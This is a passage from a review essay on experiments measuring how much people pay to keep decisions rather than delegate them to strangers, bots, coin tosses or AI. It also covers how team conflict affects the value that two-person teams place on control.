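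The average participant was equally likely to keep the choice or delegate it when the adviser was worth £8.15, which implies a control premium of £3.15. In the trials with losses, the premium was £4.18. Participants slightly overestimated their own success rate, putting it at 57% on average. After adjusting for this, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues still found premiums of £2.50 and £3.53. The £2.50 premium is about 44% of what participants thought their own guess was worth, a far larger share than in the other experiments.

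Several features of the task could have raised the amount participants gave up to choose for themselves. They received the average result of ten trials drawn from 120, so giving up £3.15 in one trial cost them less than 3 pence on average. Anyone who delegated had to watch a message saying that the adviser was choosing, and guessing may have been less dull. Participants also saw the shapes before deciding whether to delegate, so someone who expected to be right 57% of the time overall may have felt surer about certain pairs and made those choices themselves. A single estimate made at the end would not capture this. Some participants may also have distrusted algorithms in general.

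Regret is a less likely explanation here than in the card game. Participants saw no results during the delegation trials, so they had little to regret. The researchers also thought that people facing losses might delegate to avoid blaming themselves for a bad choice, but participants delegated about as often in trials with losses as in the others. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues mention unknown odds as a possible cause. They told participants the adviser's success rate, but people may still have felt less certain about what would happen if they delegated.

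Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also asked participants how often they had made the right decision about delegating. The answers were on average close to the true figure of about 74%, and the researchers suggest that participants knew what control was costing them. But a person can know that she is wrong a quarter of the time without knowing that her mistakes are nearly always to keep control when she should have delegated.

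### Choosing between equally good options

In all three experiments, people might have kept control because they expected to get something better. Freundt and colleagues removed this reason by finding, for each participant, two lotteries she considered equally good. They then asked how much she would pay to choose between the two herself.

Lottery A always gave a 75% chance of 1,600 points and a 25% chance of 600, for an expected value of 1,350. Lottery B gave an even chance of 600 points or a larger prize, which varied. Someone who cares only about expected value would find the two equally good when the larger prize is 2,100, since B then also has an expected value of 1,350. A more cautious person might need 2,400. Each participant made ten choices between A and a version of B. For most of these, a computer program used the participant's earlier answers to pick the larger prize that would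 reveal the most about their preferences. If they answered consistently, the program could find, to within 10 points, the prize that made them indifferent between A and B.

She then saw A alongside her own equally good version of B and received ten offers. In each, she could choose between the two herself or let another participant choose for her. Choosing herself cost 10 to 600 points in some offers and earned her a bonus of up to 600 points in others. The other participant received a fixed payment whatever happened.

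When the two lotteries are equally good, the instrumental part of the condition for keeping a choice cancels out, and only d, the value of choosing in itself, is left to compare with the price p. Suppose the cautious participant values each lottery as much as a sure 1,250 points. The result is worth 1,250 to her whether she or the stranger picks, so the condition becomes 1,250 − 1,250 + d > p, or d > p. The highest price she is willing to pay therefore measures d.

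She now expects something worth 1,250 whether she thinks the stranger will almost certainly pick A or has no idea what he will do, so neither overconfidence nor unknown odds can explain why she would pay to make the choice herself. And since her choice affects nobody else's pay, she can't be paying for power over the stranger.

Freundt and colleagues ran the experiment on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money, in June 2021 and January 2022. They excluded 370 people whose answers did not reveal a point of indifference, leaving 1,422. On average these participants would pay 67 points to choose for themselves, or 5.0% of the expected value of lottery A. The average conceals large differences:

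- 53.8% would pay to choose, by an average of 184 points (14% of the expected value)
- 19.1% would pay nothing either way
- 27.1% would pay to have the stranger choose, by an average of 119 points (9%)

The sums were tiny, with 67 points worth less than 7 pence, so the researchers repeated the experiment in a laboratory at the University of Fribourg, where points were worth several times as much. Just over 120 students took part. They would pay 43 points on average, about 3% of the expected value, and 45.5% of them would pay something. Their average was not statistically significantly different from the online average, so the result does not seem to depend on the sums being negligible.

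The method depends on the lotteries being equally good. If the program misjudged someone's point of indifference, she would prefer one lottery and have an ordinary reason to choose for herself. Such errors can only raise the apparent value of choice. But the 49% of participants who had answered most consistently, for whom the program's estimates were most precise, would pay 5.6% of the expected value, slightly more than the rest. Freundt and colleagues calculate that any remaining advantage from choosing was worth less than 1% to this group. Using three other models of attitudes to risk and to paying changed the estimates by less than one point on average (Freundt, Herz and Kopp, *Online Appendix*, 2026).

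Participants who kept the choice picked lottery A 49.3% of the time and B 50.7%. This even split is only weak evidence that they were indifferent, because half of them could have strongly preferred A and the other half B. Better evidence is that people whose version of B had a bigger prize were no more likely to pick it, which suggests that the bigger prize only compensated them for the risk.

### Whether questionnaires measure the same thing

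Psychologists usually study the wish for control with questionnaires. Freundt and colleagues gave about 790 participants four well-known ones, along with a question from the World Values Survey about how much freedom and control people feel they have. None of the answers meaningfully predicted how much participants would pay to make a choice themselves.

The researchers' explanation is that the questionnaires measure how much control people think they have, whereas the experiment measures how much they want. This makes sense for most of the scales, since a person who feels in charge of her life may or may not want another decision to make. It makes less sense for the Desirability of Control scale, which, according to Owens and colleagues, includes questions about whether people like to make decisions for themselves. If the experiment measured a general taste for deciding, one would expect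 its results to have at least some relationship with that scale.

The lack of a correlation may have other causes. Answers to questionnaires often correlate only weakly with choices made for money. A person may also care a great deal about choosing her job and not at all about choosing between two lotteries. The participants in this experiment had no reason to care which lottery they got. This helps isolate the value of choosing itself, but it may also make the choice less worth having. Freundt and colleagues say the preference for choosing may depend heavily on context, and they have tested it only with lotteries.

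They also point out that the experiment may measure the value of one additional choice. If control is like most goods, people value each extra choice less when they already have plenty. Participants made many decisions in their daily lives, so their willingness to pay for one more might be a poor guide to what they would pay to keep the last few.

### Replacing the stranger with a coin

People could prefer to choose because they enjoy choosing or because they dislike having someone else choose for them. In August 2023, Freundt and colleagues repeated the online experiment, but this time a coin toss picked the lottery for participants who delegated. Of 246 people, 195 gave usable answers.

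| | Stranger chooses | Coin toss chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,422 | 195 |
| Average willingness to pay | 67 points | 33 points |
| Share of expected value | 5.0% | 2.4% |
| Would pay to choose | 53.8% | 46.7% |
| Would pay nothing either way | 19.1% | 22.1% |
| Would pay to delegate | 27.1% | 31.3% |

In the coin experiment, average willingness to pay fell by half. Among the most consistent participants, it fell from 76 points to 15, which was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, though this group had only 97 people in the coin experiment. Much of the premium therefore seems to come from not wanting another person to decide.

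The researchers did not randomly assign people to the stranger or the coin. They recruited the coin group more than a year later and excluded Americans, who had made up nearly a quarter of the January 2022 sample, so some of the difference could reflect who took part. Unlike most delegates, a coin also has no judgement, so the result does not necessarily apply to an AI system.

It is also unclear why people pay the remaining 33 points. Some may feel that using a coin toss to decide means giving up control. Others may feel that they keep control, since they chose to toss the coin and know the exact odds. People in this second group might be paying because they dislike randomness.

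For the cautious participant whose version of B has a 2,400-point prize, tossing a coin between A and B gives a 37.5% chance of 600 points, a 37.5% chance of 1,600 and a 25% chance of 2,400. In the standard theory of choice under risk, this mixture is exactly as good as A or B alone. But some people prefer mixtures, and the economist Mark Machina argued in 1985 that others might dislike them. Participants would pay to delegate if they like mixtures and to choose if they dislike them. The same could apply when a stranger decides, because the stranger's choice is also partly random from the participant's point of view.

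A preference for randomising could explain some of the results. In an earlier experiment by Agranov and Ortoleva, 29% of people paid to have their choice randomised, close to the shares who would pay to delegate in the present experiment. People who like randomising also tend to switch between options they find about equally good, which would make them look moderately consistent in the first part of the present experiment. Moderately consistent participants were indeed more likely to pay to delegate than the most consistent ones (34% versus 22%).

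Dislike of randomness probably doesn't explain the whole premium. If it did, people should have paid about as much to avoid the coin as to avoid the stranger, but they paid half as much. Dislike of randomness could still explain all of the remaining 33 points. Freundt and colleagues say they cannot tell from their experiment how much of the preference is about autonomy and how much is about randomness.

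### Comparing the sizes

Estimates of what people give up for control range from about 2% to 44%. The card game is not in the table because it showed that people gave up money but did not measure the most they would have given up.

| Experiment | What a person kept | Average sacrifice | Percentage of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartling and colleagues | A project that also set another player's pay | 16.7% | Stated value of the control lottery |
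| Bartling and colleagues | The same project | 7.1% | Expected payoff of the control lottery |
| Owens and colleagues | A bet on her own quiz answer | 8–15% | Expected earnings from the bets |
| Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues | A guess between two shapes | 44% | What she thought her guess was worth, in trials with gains |
| Freundt and colleagues, stranger | A choice between equally good lotteries | 5.0% | Expected value of lottery A |
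| Freundt and colleagues, coin | The same choice | 2.4% | Expected value of lottery A |

The 16.7% and 7.1% figures come from the same decisions by the same people, with and without an adjustment for risk, so they are not the ends of a range for one quantity.

The 5.0% is a price that people accepted directly for a choice that required no effort and affected only themselves. The delegation game also involved another player's pay, and participants could make mistakes about effort. Freundt and colleagues think their estimate is lower because they isolated a single motive and removed more of the other explanations. That is plausible, but the 12-point difference between 5% and 17% does not measure the value of power over others, because the experiments used different participants, tasks, stakes and methods of calculating the percentages.

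An average is also a poor guide to how soon people would delegate. In the online experiment with a stranger, the median willingness to pay was only 12 points, less than 1% of the expected value. About 46% of participants placed no value on choosing or preferred not to choose, so they would delegate to a stranger for any gain, however small. At the other extreme, 30 people paid every price they saw.

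## Why some people want control and others avoid it

An investor may refuse to let anyone else pick her funds because she dislikes being subject to another person's choice, a motive that Ferreira and colleagues call independence. If she also invests for her brother, she may enjoy having power over what he earns. Or she may want to carry out her own decision, which they call self-reliance. An investor who cares only about independence should be happy to let a random device decide, since no other person is choosing for her, but one who cares about self-reliance would resist that too.

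### Replacing the delegate with a bot

Ferreira and colleagues ran three versions of the delegation game with students in France and Japan. In the first, the delegate was a person, as in the original experiment. In the second, the delegate was a bot, and only the principal had money at stake. In the third, the bot decided on behalf of a passive person, who received the delegate's payoff but made no decisions. Principals knew that the bot always picked the project that paid the delegate's side more and drew its effort at random from 0 to 100.

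A principal who delegates to a bot is not subject to anyone's choice, so independence gives her no reason to keep control. If a passive person is involved, she can still enjoy deciding what that person earns. If the bot plays alone, only self-reliance is left. The researchers analysed 274 principals, between 41 and 58 for each version in each country, and measured how many points control was worth to them on average:

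| Delegate | Possible motives | France | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Independence, power, self-reliance | 41.3 | 19.3 |
| A bot deciding for a passive person | Power, self-reliance | 42.4 | 31.4 |
| A bot alone | Self-reliance | 36.5 | 40.9 |

Subtracting the second row from the first gives the value of independence, −1.1 points in France and −12.1 in Japan. Subtracting the third row from the second gives the value of power, 5.9 points in France and −9.5 in Japan. Neither French figure is statistically distinguishable from zero, and the Japanese figures are significantly negative only at the weak 10% level. The value of self-reliance is 36.5 points in France and 40.9 in Japan, and it is significant in both countries.

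These estimates are less precise than the contrast suggests. The standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −7 to 18 points for power in France, so power could still account for a fair part of the 41 points. The calculation also favors self-reliance. Independence and power are differences between versions, so any error that affects all versions equally cancels out. Self-reliance is everything that remains when the delegate is a bot, so it would include mistakes about effort or an illusion of control. The safer conclusion is that the control premium in this game does not depend on another person being there.

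A dislike of the bot's randomness may have inflated the measured value of control. Ferreira and colleagues tested this with another 172 principals in Rennes and Osaka. For some of them, the bot chose an effort of 50 or 60 with 95% probability, which made it almost predictable. If randomness had kept people from delegating, these principals should have valued control much less. In Osaka the value was lower by at most 7 points, which was not statistically significant, and in Rennes it was higher.

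This does not explain why Japanese principals valued control about 22 points more against a bot than against a person. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that these principals may place a negative value on independence and power combined. Freundt and colleagues found something closer to the opposite online, where people paid half as much to stop a coin from deciding for them as to stop a stranger from doing so.

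### Disliking interference

In *Decision Rights*, Neri and Rommeswinkel (2018) reached a different conclusion after running an auction with 244 students in Cologne. One player bids for the right to pick a card. If she wins, she sees which of two cards pays her more and takes it. If she loses, another player picks from a different pair of cards. He knows which card is better for him but not which is better for her, so she has an even chance of the higher payoff.

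Suppose the cards pay a player 75 or 25 points. Winning the decision right gets her 75 points and losing it gets her 50 on average, so the right is worth 25 points to a risk-neutral player. A cautious player would bid more to avoid the gamble, so Neri and Rommeswinkel measured each person's attitude to risk using choices between sure payments and similar gambles. After accounting for risk attitudes, players still overbid by about 20% of the difference between the high and low payoffs.

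Neri and Rommeswinkel tested whether people bid for the decision right because they want power over others or because they enjoy choosing. In half the rounds, the bidder's card did not affect the other player's payoff, and bids were about the same as in the rounds where it did. In another version, the winner found only one card, which always paid her the higher amount. Winning protected her from the other player's choice but left her nothing to choose, and people still overbid by about as much. The researchers conclude that most participants wanted the decision right because they disliked letting someone else interfere in their outcomes.

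In every version of this experiment, the other player made the decision when the bidder lost, so the estimate for interference includes anything else that made people bid more than their choices between gambles implied. Neri and Rommeswinkel acknowledge this but think it unlikely to explain the result, since people also overvalue control in quite different games. The delegation game favoured self-reliance in the same way. Each study attributes the premium to the one motive that was present in every version of its experiment, which makes their disagreement less surprising.

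Ferreira and colleagues offer another explanation. In their game, the principal chooses a project and an effort level before the computer assigns the decision right. If she loses that right, her decision goes unused. In the auction, people bid before they know which card they want, so they have no decision to carry out. Self-reliance may matter only after a person has made up her mind, and independence may matter more before that.

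### Enjoying power over other people

Both experiments found little desire for power over others, but they also gave participants little such power. In the delegation game, the principal affects the other person's pay mainly by changing the chance that a project succeeds. In the auction, the winner does not know which card would help the other player.

*Preferences for Power* (Pikulina and Tergiman, 2019) provides more direct evidence. Each of the 288 students in the study could accept 12.30 dollars for herself and the same for another student, or pay up to 2 dollars to set the other student's pay anywhere from zero to 16.30 dollars. Suppose she pays 1 dollar and gives the other student 8. She might like that outcome, or she might like setting someone's pay. The researchers later had her choose between 12.30 each and the same outcome as before, 11.30 for herself and 8 for the other student,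 with both options fixed in advance. If she now takes the 12.30, she was paying for the act of deciding.

About 28% of participants had a taste for power and showed no concern for the other student's earnings. Including people who had both motives, 36% had a taste for power. Those in the 28% group would give up over 10% of their potential pay to decide. The amounts they gave the other student covered almost the whole range, whereas nearly everyone who cared about the other student's earnings always gave the maximum.

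In further versions of the experiment, hardly anyone paid for power when the recipient was a charity, although the range of amounts was the same, so it is unlikely that people were paying merely for a larger set of options. The taste for power also nearly vanished when paying meant that a computer would draw the other student's pay at random. Pikulina and Tergiman connect this to the results of Ferreira and colleagues and of Neri and Rommeswinkel: people will pay to determine what someone gets, but not to influence it through chance.

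Gomez-Martinez and Herz (2025), in *Who wants Power?*, asked whether people would pay to have power when the alternative is to have none. They adapted the method of Freundt and colleagues, replacing the two lotteries with two ways of dividing money between strangers that each participant considered equally good. Participants in six countries said how much they would pay to choose the division themselves rather than let someone else choose. The division chosen did not affect their own earnings.

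Of the 1,514 people for whom the method worked, 41.4% would pay to decide, 39.8% would pay nothing either way, and 18.8% would pay to avoid deciding. The average price was 2.5% of the money they had for this part of the experiment. People who would pay more for power tended to care less about equality and view authoritarian government more favourably.

The design rules out a desire for independence as the explanation, since nobody was choosing for the participant, but it does not rule out self-reliance. Someone who likes to make decisions would also pay to choose between two divisions, and just as readily if the choice affected no one. Pikulina and Tergiman's charity version is better evidence that people value the choice only when another person is the recipient. Together, the studies suggest that a sizeable minority enjoys power when it is direct and visible, but they give little reason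 to think that power explains the premium in the delegation game.

### Losing an option to chance

Even the bot in the delegation game took over the decision and picked a project the principal liked less. *Taking a Load Off* (Korting, 2019) removed the delegate altogether. It studied electricity contracts that pay households to let the utility switch off their air conditioning when supply is short. Few households sign up, but that could be because they distrust the company. In the laboratory version, people lost control purely by chance, with no company involved.

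Participants searched for hidden words and earned a dollar for each one they found in 30 seconds. They could pay for another 30 seconds, except that in some rounds there was a known probability that this option would not be available. Korting asked what flat fee they would pay to have the extra time for certain. For a risk-neutral participant the answer should be

flat fee = (1 − p) × usual price + p × worth of the extra time

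where p is the probability of losing the option. If the extra time is worth 2 dollars to her, usually costs 50 cents and is unavailable 10% of the time, she should pay 45 + 20 = 65 cents. If she would pay 75, the control premium is 10 cents, or about 15%.

Korting found an average premium of 9% to 32%, and 76% of participants had a positive premium. The premium rose almost in proportion to both the stakes and the probability of losing the option. She also offered lotteries in which the option sometimes became very expensive instead of disappearing. Participants who turn down the option because the price is more than the extra time is worth finish with 30 seconds, just as they would if it had disappeared, but they have made the choice themselves. Korting used this comparison to rule out other explanations, such as a tendency to give small probabilities too much weight.

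Nobody else chose for these participants or was affected by their choices, so a desire for independence from others or power over them cannot explain the premium. The reasons participants gave suggest that they overestimated how useful the option would be, so the premium may not reflect a pure taste for deciding either. A household that made the same mistake would demand too much money to give up control of its air conditioner, but better information might change its mind.

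### Preferring not to decide

Freundt and colleagues found that 27% of people would pay to have a stranger choose for them. *When Do Individuals Give Up Agency?* (Dykstra, Exley and Niederle, 2022) helps explain why. Participants faced 18 investment problems, such as choosing between a sure $2 and an even chance of $3 or $1.50. They could pay 25 cents to use their own choice, or accept the choice of "Pat", another participant whose choices were typical, for free.

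One group had already made a choice in every problem, and paying meant that choice would stand. They let Pat decide 31% of the time. Another group had not seen the problems before, so anyone who paid then had to make a choice. They let Pat decide 55% of the time.

People in the second group had less experience and had a decision to avoid. To separate these causes, the researchers added groups who had already chosen once but would have to choose again if they paid. The need to choose again accounted for about two thirds of the 24-point gap, and experience for the rest. Reminding some of these participants of their earlier choice, which they could have repeated, made no difference.

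A participant might pay 25 cents to avoid Pat's attitude to risk, so these percentages do not measure intrinsic value. The comparison between groups is more informative because the fee and the investments were the same for everyone. It suggests that people want their decisions carried out more than they want to make them, which fits the idea that self-reliance begins once a person has decided.

The delegation game may produce such large premiums partly because principals choose a project and an effort either way, so delegating saves them no thought. In the experiment by Freundt and colleagues, people who delegated did not have to choose a lottery, and far more participants were glad to delegate. Most decisions outside the laboratory are closer to that experiment. Someone who delegates a tax return wants the result and also wants to be spared the work of deciding.

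*Delegation and motivation* (Angst and Borowiecki, 2013) studied 130 people in a game between principals and agents and found that agents disliked being handed a decision and considered it a burden. By contrast, 20% of participants in an experiment in *Don’t Patronize Me! An Experiment on Preferences for Authorship* (Lübbecke and Schnedler, 2019) rejected help.

People may also delegate to escape blame. In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), Bartling and Fischbacher let participants choose between a fair and an unfair division of money or delegate that choice. Those who would lose from the unfair division could then punish the others. When a delegate chose the unfair division, they mainly punished the delegate, and the chance to shift blame was a strong motive for delegating. Avoiding punishment is an instrumental benefit, so a manager who hands an unpopular decision to a consultant may still value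 control for its own sake. Blame from others cannot explain why people paid to avoid choosing between lotteries in private, though some may have wanted to avoid blaming themselves.

### Keeping one's own answer in play

In most of these experiments, people must choose between having control and giving it up. Estache, Foucart and Georgalos (2025) tested an intermediate arrangement in *Delegating decisions to a lottery can reduce preference for control*. The figures here come from the 2024 working paper version, *Preference for Control vs. Random Dictatorship*.

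Students at Lancaster University had to find the cheapest of four baskets of groceries, and a correct answer paid 5 pounds. As in the experiment by Owens and colleagues, they estimated their own and a partner's chances of being right. One group of 62 then chose whose answer would determine their pay for each task. They chose their own 66% of the time, although by their estimates it was the better choice only 54% of the time. Another group of 60 chose between their own answer and a lottery that used either their own or their partner's with equal probability. This group chose their own answer 52% of the time, when by their estimates it was the better choice 54% of the time, so the preference for control had disappeared.

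If people had a fixed taste for control, it should have shown up at least as clearly when the alternative was the lottery. Suppose a student gives herself a 50% chance of being right and her partner 60%. Choosing her own answer over her partner's costs her 50 pence on average, but choosing it over the lottery costs only 25 pence, because the lottery uses her answer half the time. If having her own answer count for certain is worth 30 pence to her, she should accept her partner's answer but refuse the lottery.

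One explanation is that people feel in control as long as their answer might count. If s and m are the chances that she and her partner are right, and c is the value of control, she then insists on her own answer when

s + c > (s + m)/2 + c

Here c cancels out, leaving s > m, the rule that maximises her expected pay. Estache and colleagues suggest instead that people may like randomising, and that this offsets their taste for control. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

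Careless choices could also produce a figure close to 50%, and students followed a consistent rule less often when the alternative was the lottery (30% versus 55%). But their choices tracked their estimates equally closely in both groups, so carelessness is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The sample was also small, at about 60 people per group. As in the original experiment, everyone did the task either way, so the result is about whose answer counts rather than who has to decide.

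The last column of the table is an inference from these results. No experiment has compared all of these forms of delegation.

| Motive | Test | Result | Delegation that would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Replace a human delegate with a bot; bid to keep another player from choosing | No positive effect in France or Japan; the best explanation for most bidders in Cologne | To a rule or device that puts no other person in charge |
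| Power | Add a passive person to the bot game; pay to set or divide other people's money | No positive effect in the bot game; 36% to 41% pay when power is direct | Of one's own affairs, while keeping the say over other people's |
| Self-reliance | Delegate to a bot alone; lose an option by chance | 37 to 41 points; a premium of 9% to 32% | Of the work of carrying out a decision already made, or to a lottery that may use one's own answer |
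| Avoiding a decision | Offer to delegate before or after people have chosen | 55% delegate before, 31% after | To any acceptable delegate, before making up one's mind |
| Avoiding blame | Let the losers punish whoever they hold responsible | They punish mainly the delegate | To someone whom others will hold responsible |

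## How teams value decision rights

In all the experiments so far, one person held the decision right. In companies and governments, boards, committees and project teams hold many decision rights jointly. Buffat and colleagues ran the delegation game with pairs of people acting as a single principal. On average, the pairs valued control at 17.6%, about the same as the 17.0% for individuals. But pairs that worked well together valued it at only 8.6%, while pairs that had trouble working together valued it at 38.7%. Only nine pairs had trouble, so this difference is promising but not yet established.

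### Why economists expected teams to care less

Experiments have found that teams choose differently from individuals, although in standard theory a team whose members all earn the same should choose as one person would. Charness and Sutter (2012), in *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions*, conclude that groups behave more like the selfish, calculating players of economic theory than individuals do, and are less subject to biases and social concerns.

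*Are Groups More Rational than Individuals?* (Kugler, Kausel and Kocher, 2012) reviews 25 years of research comparing group and individual decisions. In one experiment it describes, group discussion reduced overconfidence by 24%. In another, groups made fewer errors than individuals when choosing between risky options, and larger groups made fewer still. Groups were more selfish than individuals in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate.

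There were therefore two reasons to expect teams to value control less than individuals do. If people demand too much from a delegate by mistake, a partner may catch the error. If they do so because they like being in charge, a team that pays more attention to money should give that preference less weight.

But groups don't do better than individuals at everything. Kugler and colleagues note that groups do best on problems where members recognise the right answer once somebody says it. Finding the most profitable effort in the delegation game is such a problem, but deciding how much to value being in charge is not. Their review also describes an experiment in which groups were more likely than individuals to keep putting money into a failing project.

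### Two people sharing one decision right

Buffat and colleagues recruited 210 participants at the University of Cologne. Sixty played as individual principals, and another sixty formed 30 two-person teams. The other 90 were delegates, who always acted alone. Each team member received the full payoff and bore the full cost of effort, so each had as much at stake as an individual principal.

The two members stayed together for the whole session and could chat on screen at any time. In each game, both entered a minimum effort for the delegate, a project and an effort of their own. They could move on only when their entries matched. They also had to agree on a certainty equivalent for each lottery in the second part. They had no time limit. Team sessions lasted 125 minutes on average, compared with 105 for individuals.

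The averages of 17.0% and 17.6% were statistically indistinguishable, but this doesn't prove that teams and individuals value control equally. The reported p-value of 0.90 implies a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points on the difference, so a study with only 30 teams could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

### Smooth teams and conflict teams

After the experiment, each of the sixty team members reported whether they had felt excluded from the team's decisions and whether they had given up at some point. Three reported only feeling excluded, three reported only giving up, and four reported both. These ten people belonged to nine teams, which Buffat and colleagues call conflict teams. They call the other 21 smooth teams.

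| | Individuals | Smooth teams | Conflict teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of principals | 60 | 21 | 9 |
| Average intrinsic value | 17.0% | 8.6% | 38.7% |
| Average in games 1 to 5 | 14.1% | 7.9% | 45% |
| Average in games 6 to 10, with doubled stakes | 19.9% | 9.4% | 32% |
| Lowest and highest game | 9% and 24% | 1% and 18% | 19% and 77% |

The average for all 30 teams follows from the two groups:

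(21 × 8.6 + 9 × 38.7) / 30 = (180.6 + 348.3) / 30 = 17.6

The conflict teams make up less than a third of the teams but contribute about two thirds of the total.

Smooth teams valued control significantly less than individuals did. In four of the ten games, their average was not significantly above zero. They may still have valued control in those games, because 21 teams are too few to detect a small value reliably. In game 2, one of the four, their average was about 8%, close to their average over all ten games.

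The teams' behaviour during the game supports the classification. Members of smooth teams entered the same first proposal for the delegate's minimum effort 89% of the time, compared with 72% in conflict teams. For their own effort, the figures were 87% and 68%. Members of conflict teams were also more likely to confirm a proposal before exchanging any messages about it (33% versus 10%).

The differences in agreement are less certain than they look. Buffat and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the expected direction as evidence, and got p-values of 0.029 and 0.042. An ordinary two-tailed test would roughly double these, putting both above the usual 5% threshold. Still, all three comparisons point the same way, so the questionnaire results probably reflected real differences in how the teams worked.

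### Whether conflict makes teams value control more

Buffat and colleagues expected teams to value control less than individuals do, and they examined how the teams worked only after the overall comparison showed no difference. In their 2020 working paper, they presented the difference between team types as the main finding, but in the version published in 2023, they gave more prominence to the replication with individuals and called the analysis of team types exploratory. That label is fair because researchers who divide a sample after seeing the main result can do so in many ways, some of which will produce a large difference by chance.

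There were also only nine conflict teams, and eight of them had just one dissatisfied member, so their label depends on one person's answers. In game 5, the average for conflict teams was 77%, with a standard error of 34 percentage points, so the true figure could be below 10% or above 140%. But a few extreme teams are unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the conflict teams also valued control significantly more in a test that uses only the rank order of the teams.

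Nobody assigned teams to be smooth or in conflict, so the difference in how much they valued control may come from who was in them. A person who hates being overruled might demand a great deal from a delegate and also find it hard to share decisions with a partner. This would raise the team's measured value of control and make conflict more likely, even if conflict itself had no effect on that value.

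The individuals may have differed in the same way. If 30% of them valued control at 38.7% and the rest at 7.7%, their average would be 17.0%, which is what the experimenters found. The teams' results would then look much the same even if working in a team changed nobody's preferences. Comparing smooth teams with all individuals is therefore somewhat unfair, because it leaves out the most troubled teams but keeps the individuals who might have caused similar trouble.

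Disagreement could also make a team's answers less accurate. One might expect random errors to cancel out, but in a percentage they don't. Suppose a cautious team in game 5 has no taste for control and, after careful thought, would value both its control lottery and its delegation lottery at 120 points. If it mistakenly states 60 for the control lottery, its measured intrinsic value is

(120 − 60) / 60 = 100%

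If it makes an equally large mistake in the other direction and states 180, the result is

(120 − 180) / 180 = −33%

The two results average to 33%, although the true value is zero. Individuals' answers have the same upward bias, but the bias grows with the size of the errors, and teams whose members have stopped talking to each other or have given up probably make larger errors.

When the payoffs doubled, the average for individuals rose, while the average for conflict teams fell from about 45% to 32%. One would expect such a drop if part of the conflict teams' figure came from carelessness, because higher stakes give people a reason to take more care. With nine teams, though, the drop could easily be chance.

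The smooth teams' figure may also have been so low because two people who talk things through make fewer mistakes. If so, part of the 17% measured for individuals may reflect error rather than a preference for control. But error is unlikely to explain the whole preference, since the most consistent participants in the experiment by Freundt and colleagues were willing to pay at least as much for decision rights as the others.

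It is also possible that conflict really does make people more attached to control. A member who has struggled to get a say within the team may be especially unwilling to lose it to an outsider, and members who have argued their way to a decision may want to see it carried out. The experiment is consistent with both explanations but does not test either one.

### What a cleaner test would randomise

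A better experiment would first measure how much each participant values control when deciding alone. It would then pair participants at random and make agreement harder for a random half of the pairs, for example by giving the two members different payoffs from the same project. If the members of a pair valued control at 10% and 20% on their own, their average would be 15%, and a joint value of 30% would be a rise of 15 points. If the average rise were larger in the pairs with the obstacle to agreement, the researchers could conclude that the obstacle caused the difference. They could also have each pair value some lotteries twice, which would show how much of the rise came from careless answers.

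Doerrenberg, Feldhaus and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Are More Libertarian than Individuals*, used part of this design to study a different question, how willing people are to restrict someone else's choices. Participants could remove options from another person's menu, such as an option to take 5 euros today and 1 euro in six months when waiting would have paid 15 euros. All 303 participants first decided alone. Then 192 of them decided again in pairs that could chat and had to agree, while the other 111 decided alone a second time.

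Pairs removed options in 26% of decisions, compared with 51% for individuals. The researchers used each person's solo choices to calculate how often pairs would have removed options if they had followed their members' preferences and settled disagreements by a coin toss. For choices between money now and later, the calculated rate was 31%, but the real pairs removed options 11% of the time. Even when both members had removed options alone, they did so together in only 68% of cases.

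The main reason seems to be that people were reluctant to suggest a restriction to a partner. Of the people who had removed options when deciding alone and then made the first proposal in their pair, only 61% proposed removing any. In a separate experiment without pairs, people also removed options less often when they had to announce their decision to others (56% versus 69%).

A person who likes being in charge may be similarly reluctant to tell a partner so. To argue for keeping a decision, she needs a reason her partner will accept, such as expected profit. This could help explain why smooth teams valued control so little, and why conflict teams, whose members more often confirmed a proposal before talking, valued it more. But the results of Doerrenberg and colleagues support this explanation only by analogy, because giving up one's own decision is different from leaving other people free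 to make theirs.

Two studies of groups that receive advice from AI bear less directly on this question. *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared groups and individuals who used AI to assess offenders' risk of reoffending. Groups were more willing to give the AI credit for correct decisions. In *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, teams discussed cases with the help of an algorithm. The researchers thought these discussions encouraged staff to keep using it, but they could not compare teams with people working alone. People kept the right to decide in both studies, so neither shows what groups would give up to keep it.

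No later study appears to have measured the intrinsic value of decision rights in teams, committees or hierarchies. An online atlas of replications lists no attempt to repeat the team experiment by Buffat and colleagues. But the atlas is incomplete, since it lists Buffat and colleagues as the only replication of the original experiment with individuals and omits the one by Ferreira and colleagues.

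### What would follow for organisations

Suppose the difference is real and the percentages carry over to business decisions. A purchasing committee can choose a supplier worth 100,000 euros to the company, or it can delegate the choice to a specialist. A committee that works smoothly would delegate once the specialist's choice was worth more than 108,600 euros. A manager deciding alone would wait until it was worth 117,000, and a committee in conflict until it was worth 138,700. As specialists improved, the committees that worked most smoothly would be the first to delegate.

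Real committees differ from these teams in ways that could change the result. Many boards decide by majority vote, so a dissatisfied member can be outvoted without holding up the decision. Other teams have a leader with the final say. Buffat and colleagues point out that such a leader decides much as an individual does, except that the decision also affects the rest of the team. They leave open how this would change the value of control. Kocher, Praxmarer and Sutter (2024) note in *Team Decision Making* that people often choose whether to join a team, which is known as self-selection. Those who dislike sharing decisions may avoid committees, which would leave fewer conflict teams than in the laboratory.

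Buffat and colleagues suggest that organisations examine how their teams reach decisions, since conflict may lead teams to keep decisions they should delegate. If conflict is the cause, resolving it would improve those decisions and make the teams quicker to delegate. Committees that could not agree would then tend to be the ones that kept decisions from AI the longest, though they are probably not the ones best placed to make them.

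## Whether people hold on to decisions when the delegate is an AI

Someone who refuses to let an AI system decide may distrust machines, or may dislike letting anyone else decide. A good track record could persuade a person who distrusts machines, but a person who dislikes delegating might refuse even a delegate she knows to be better than her. Experiments that offered people both human and AI delegates suggest that people are reluctant to delegate to either, though often less so when the delegate is an AI.

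### Distrust of machines or reluctance to delegate

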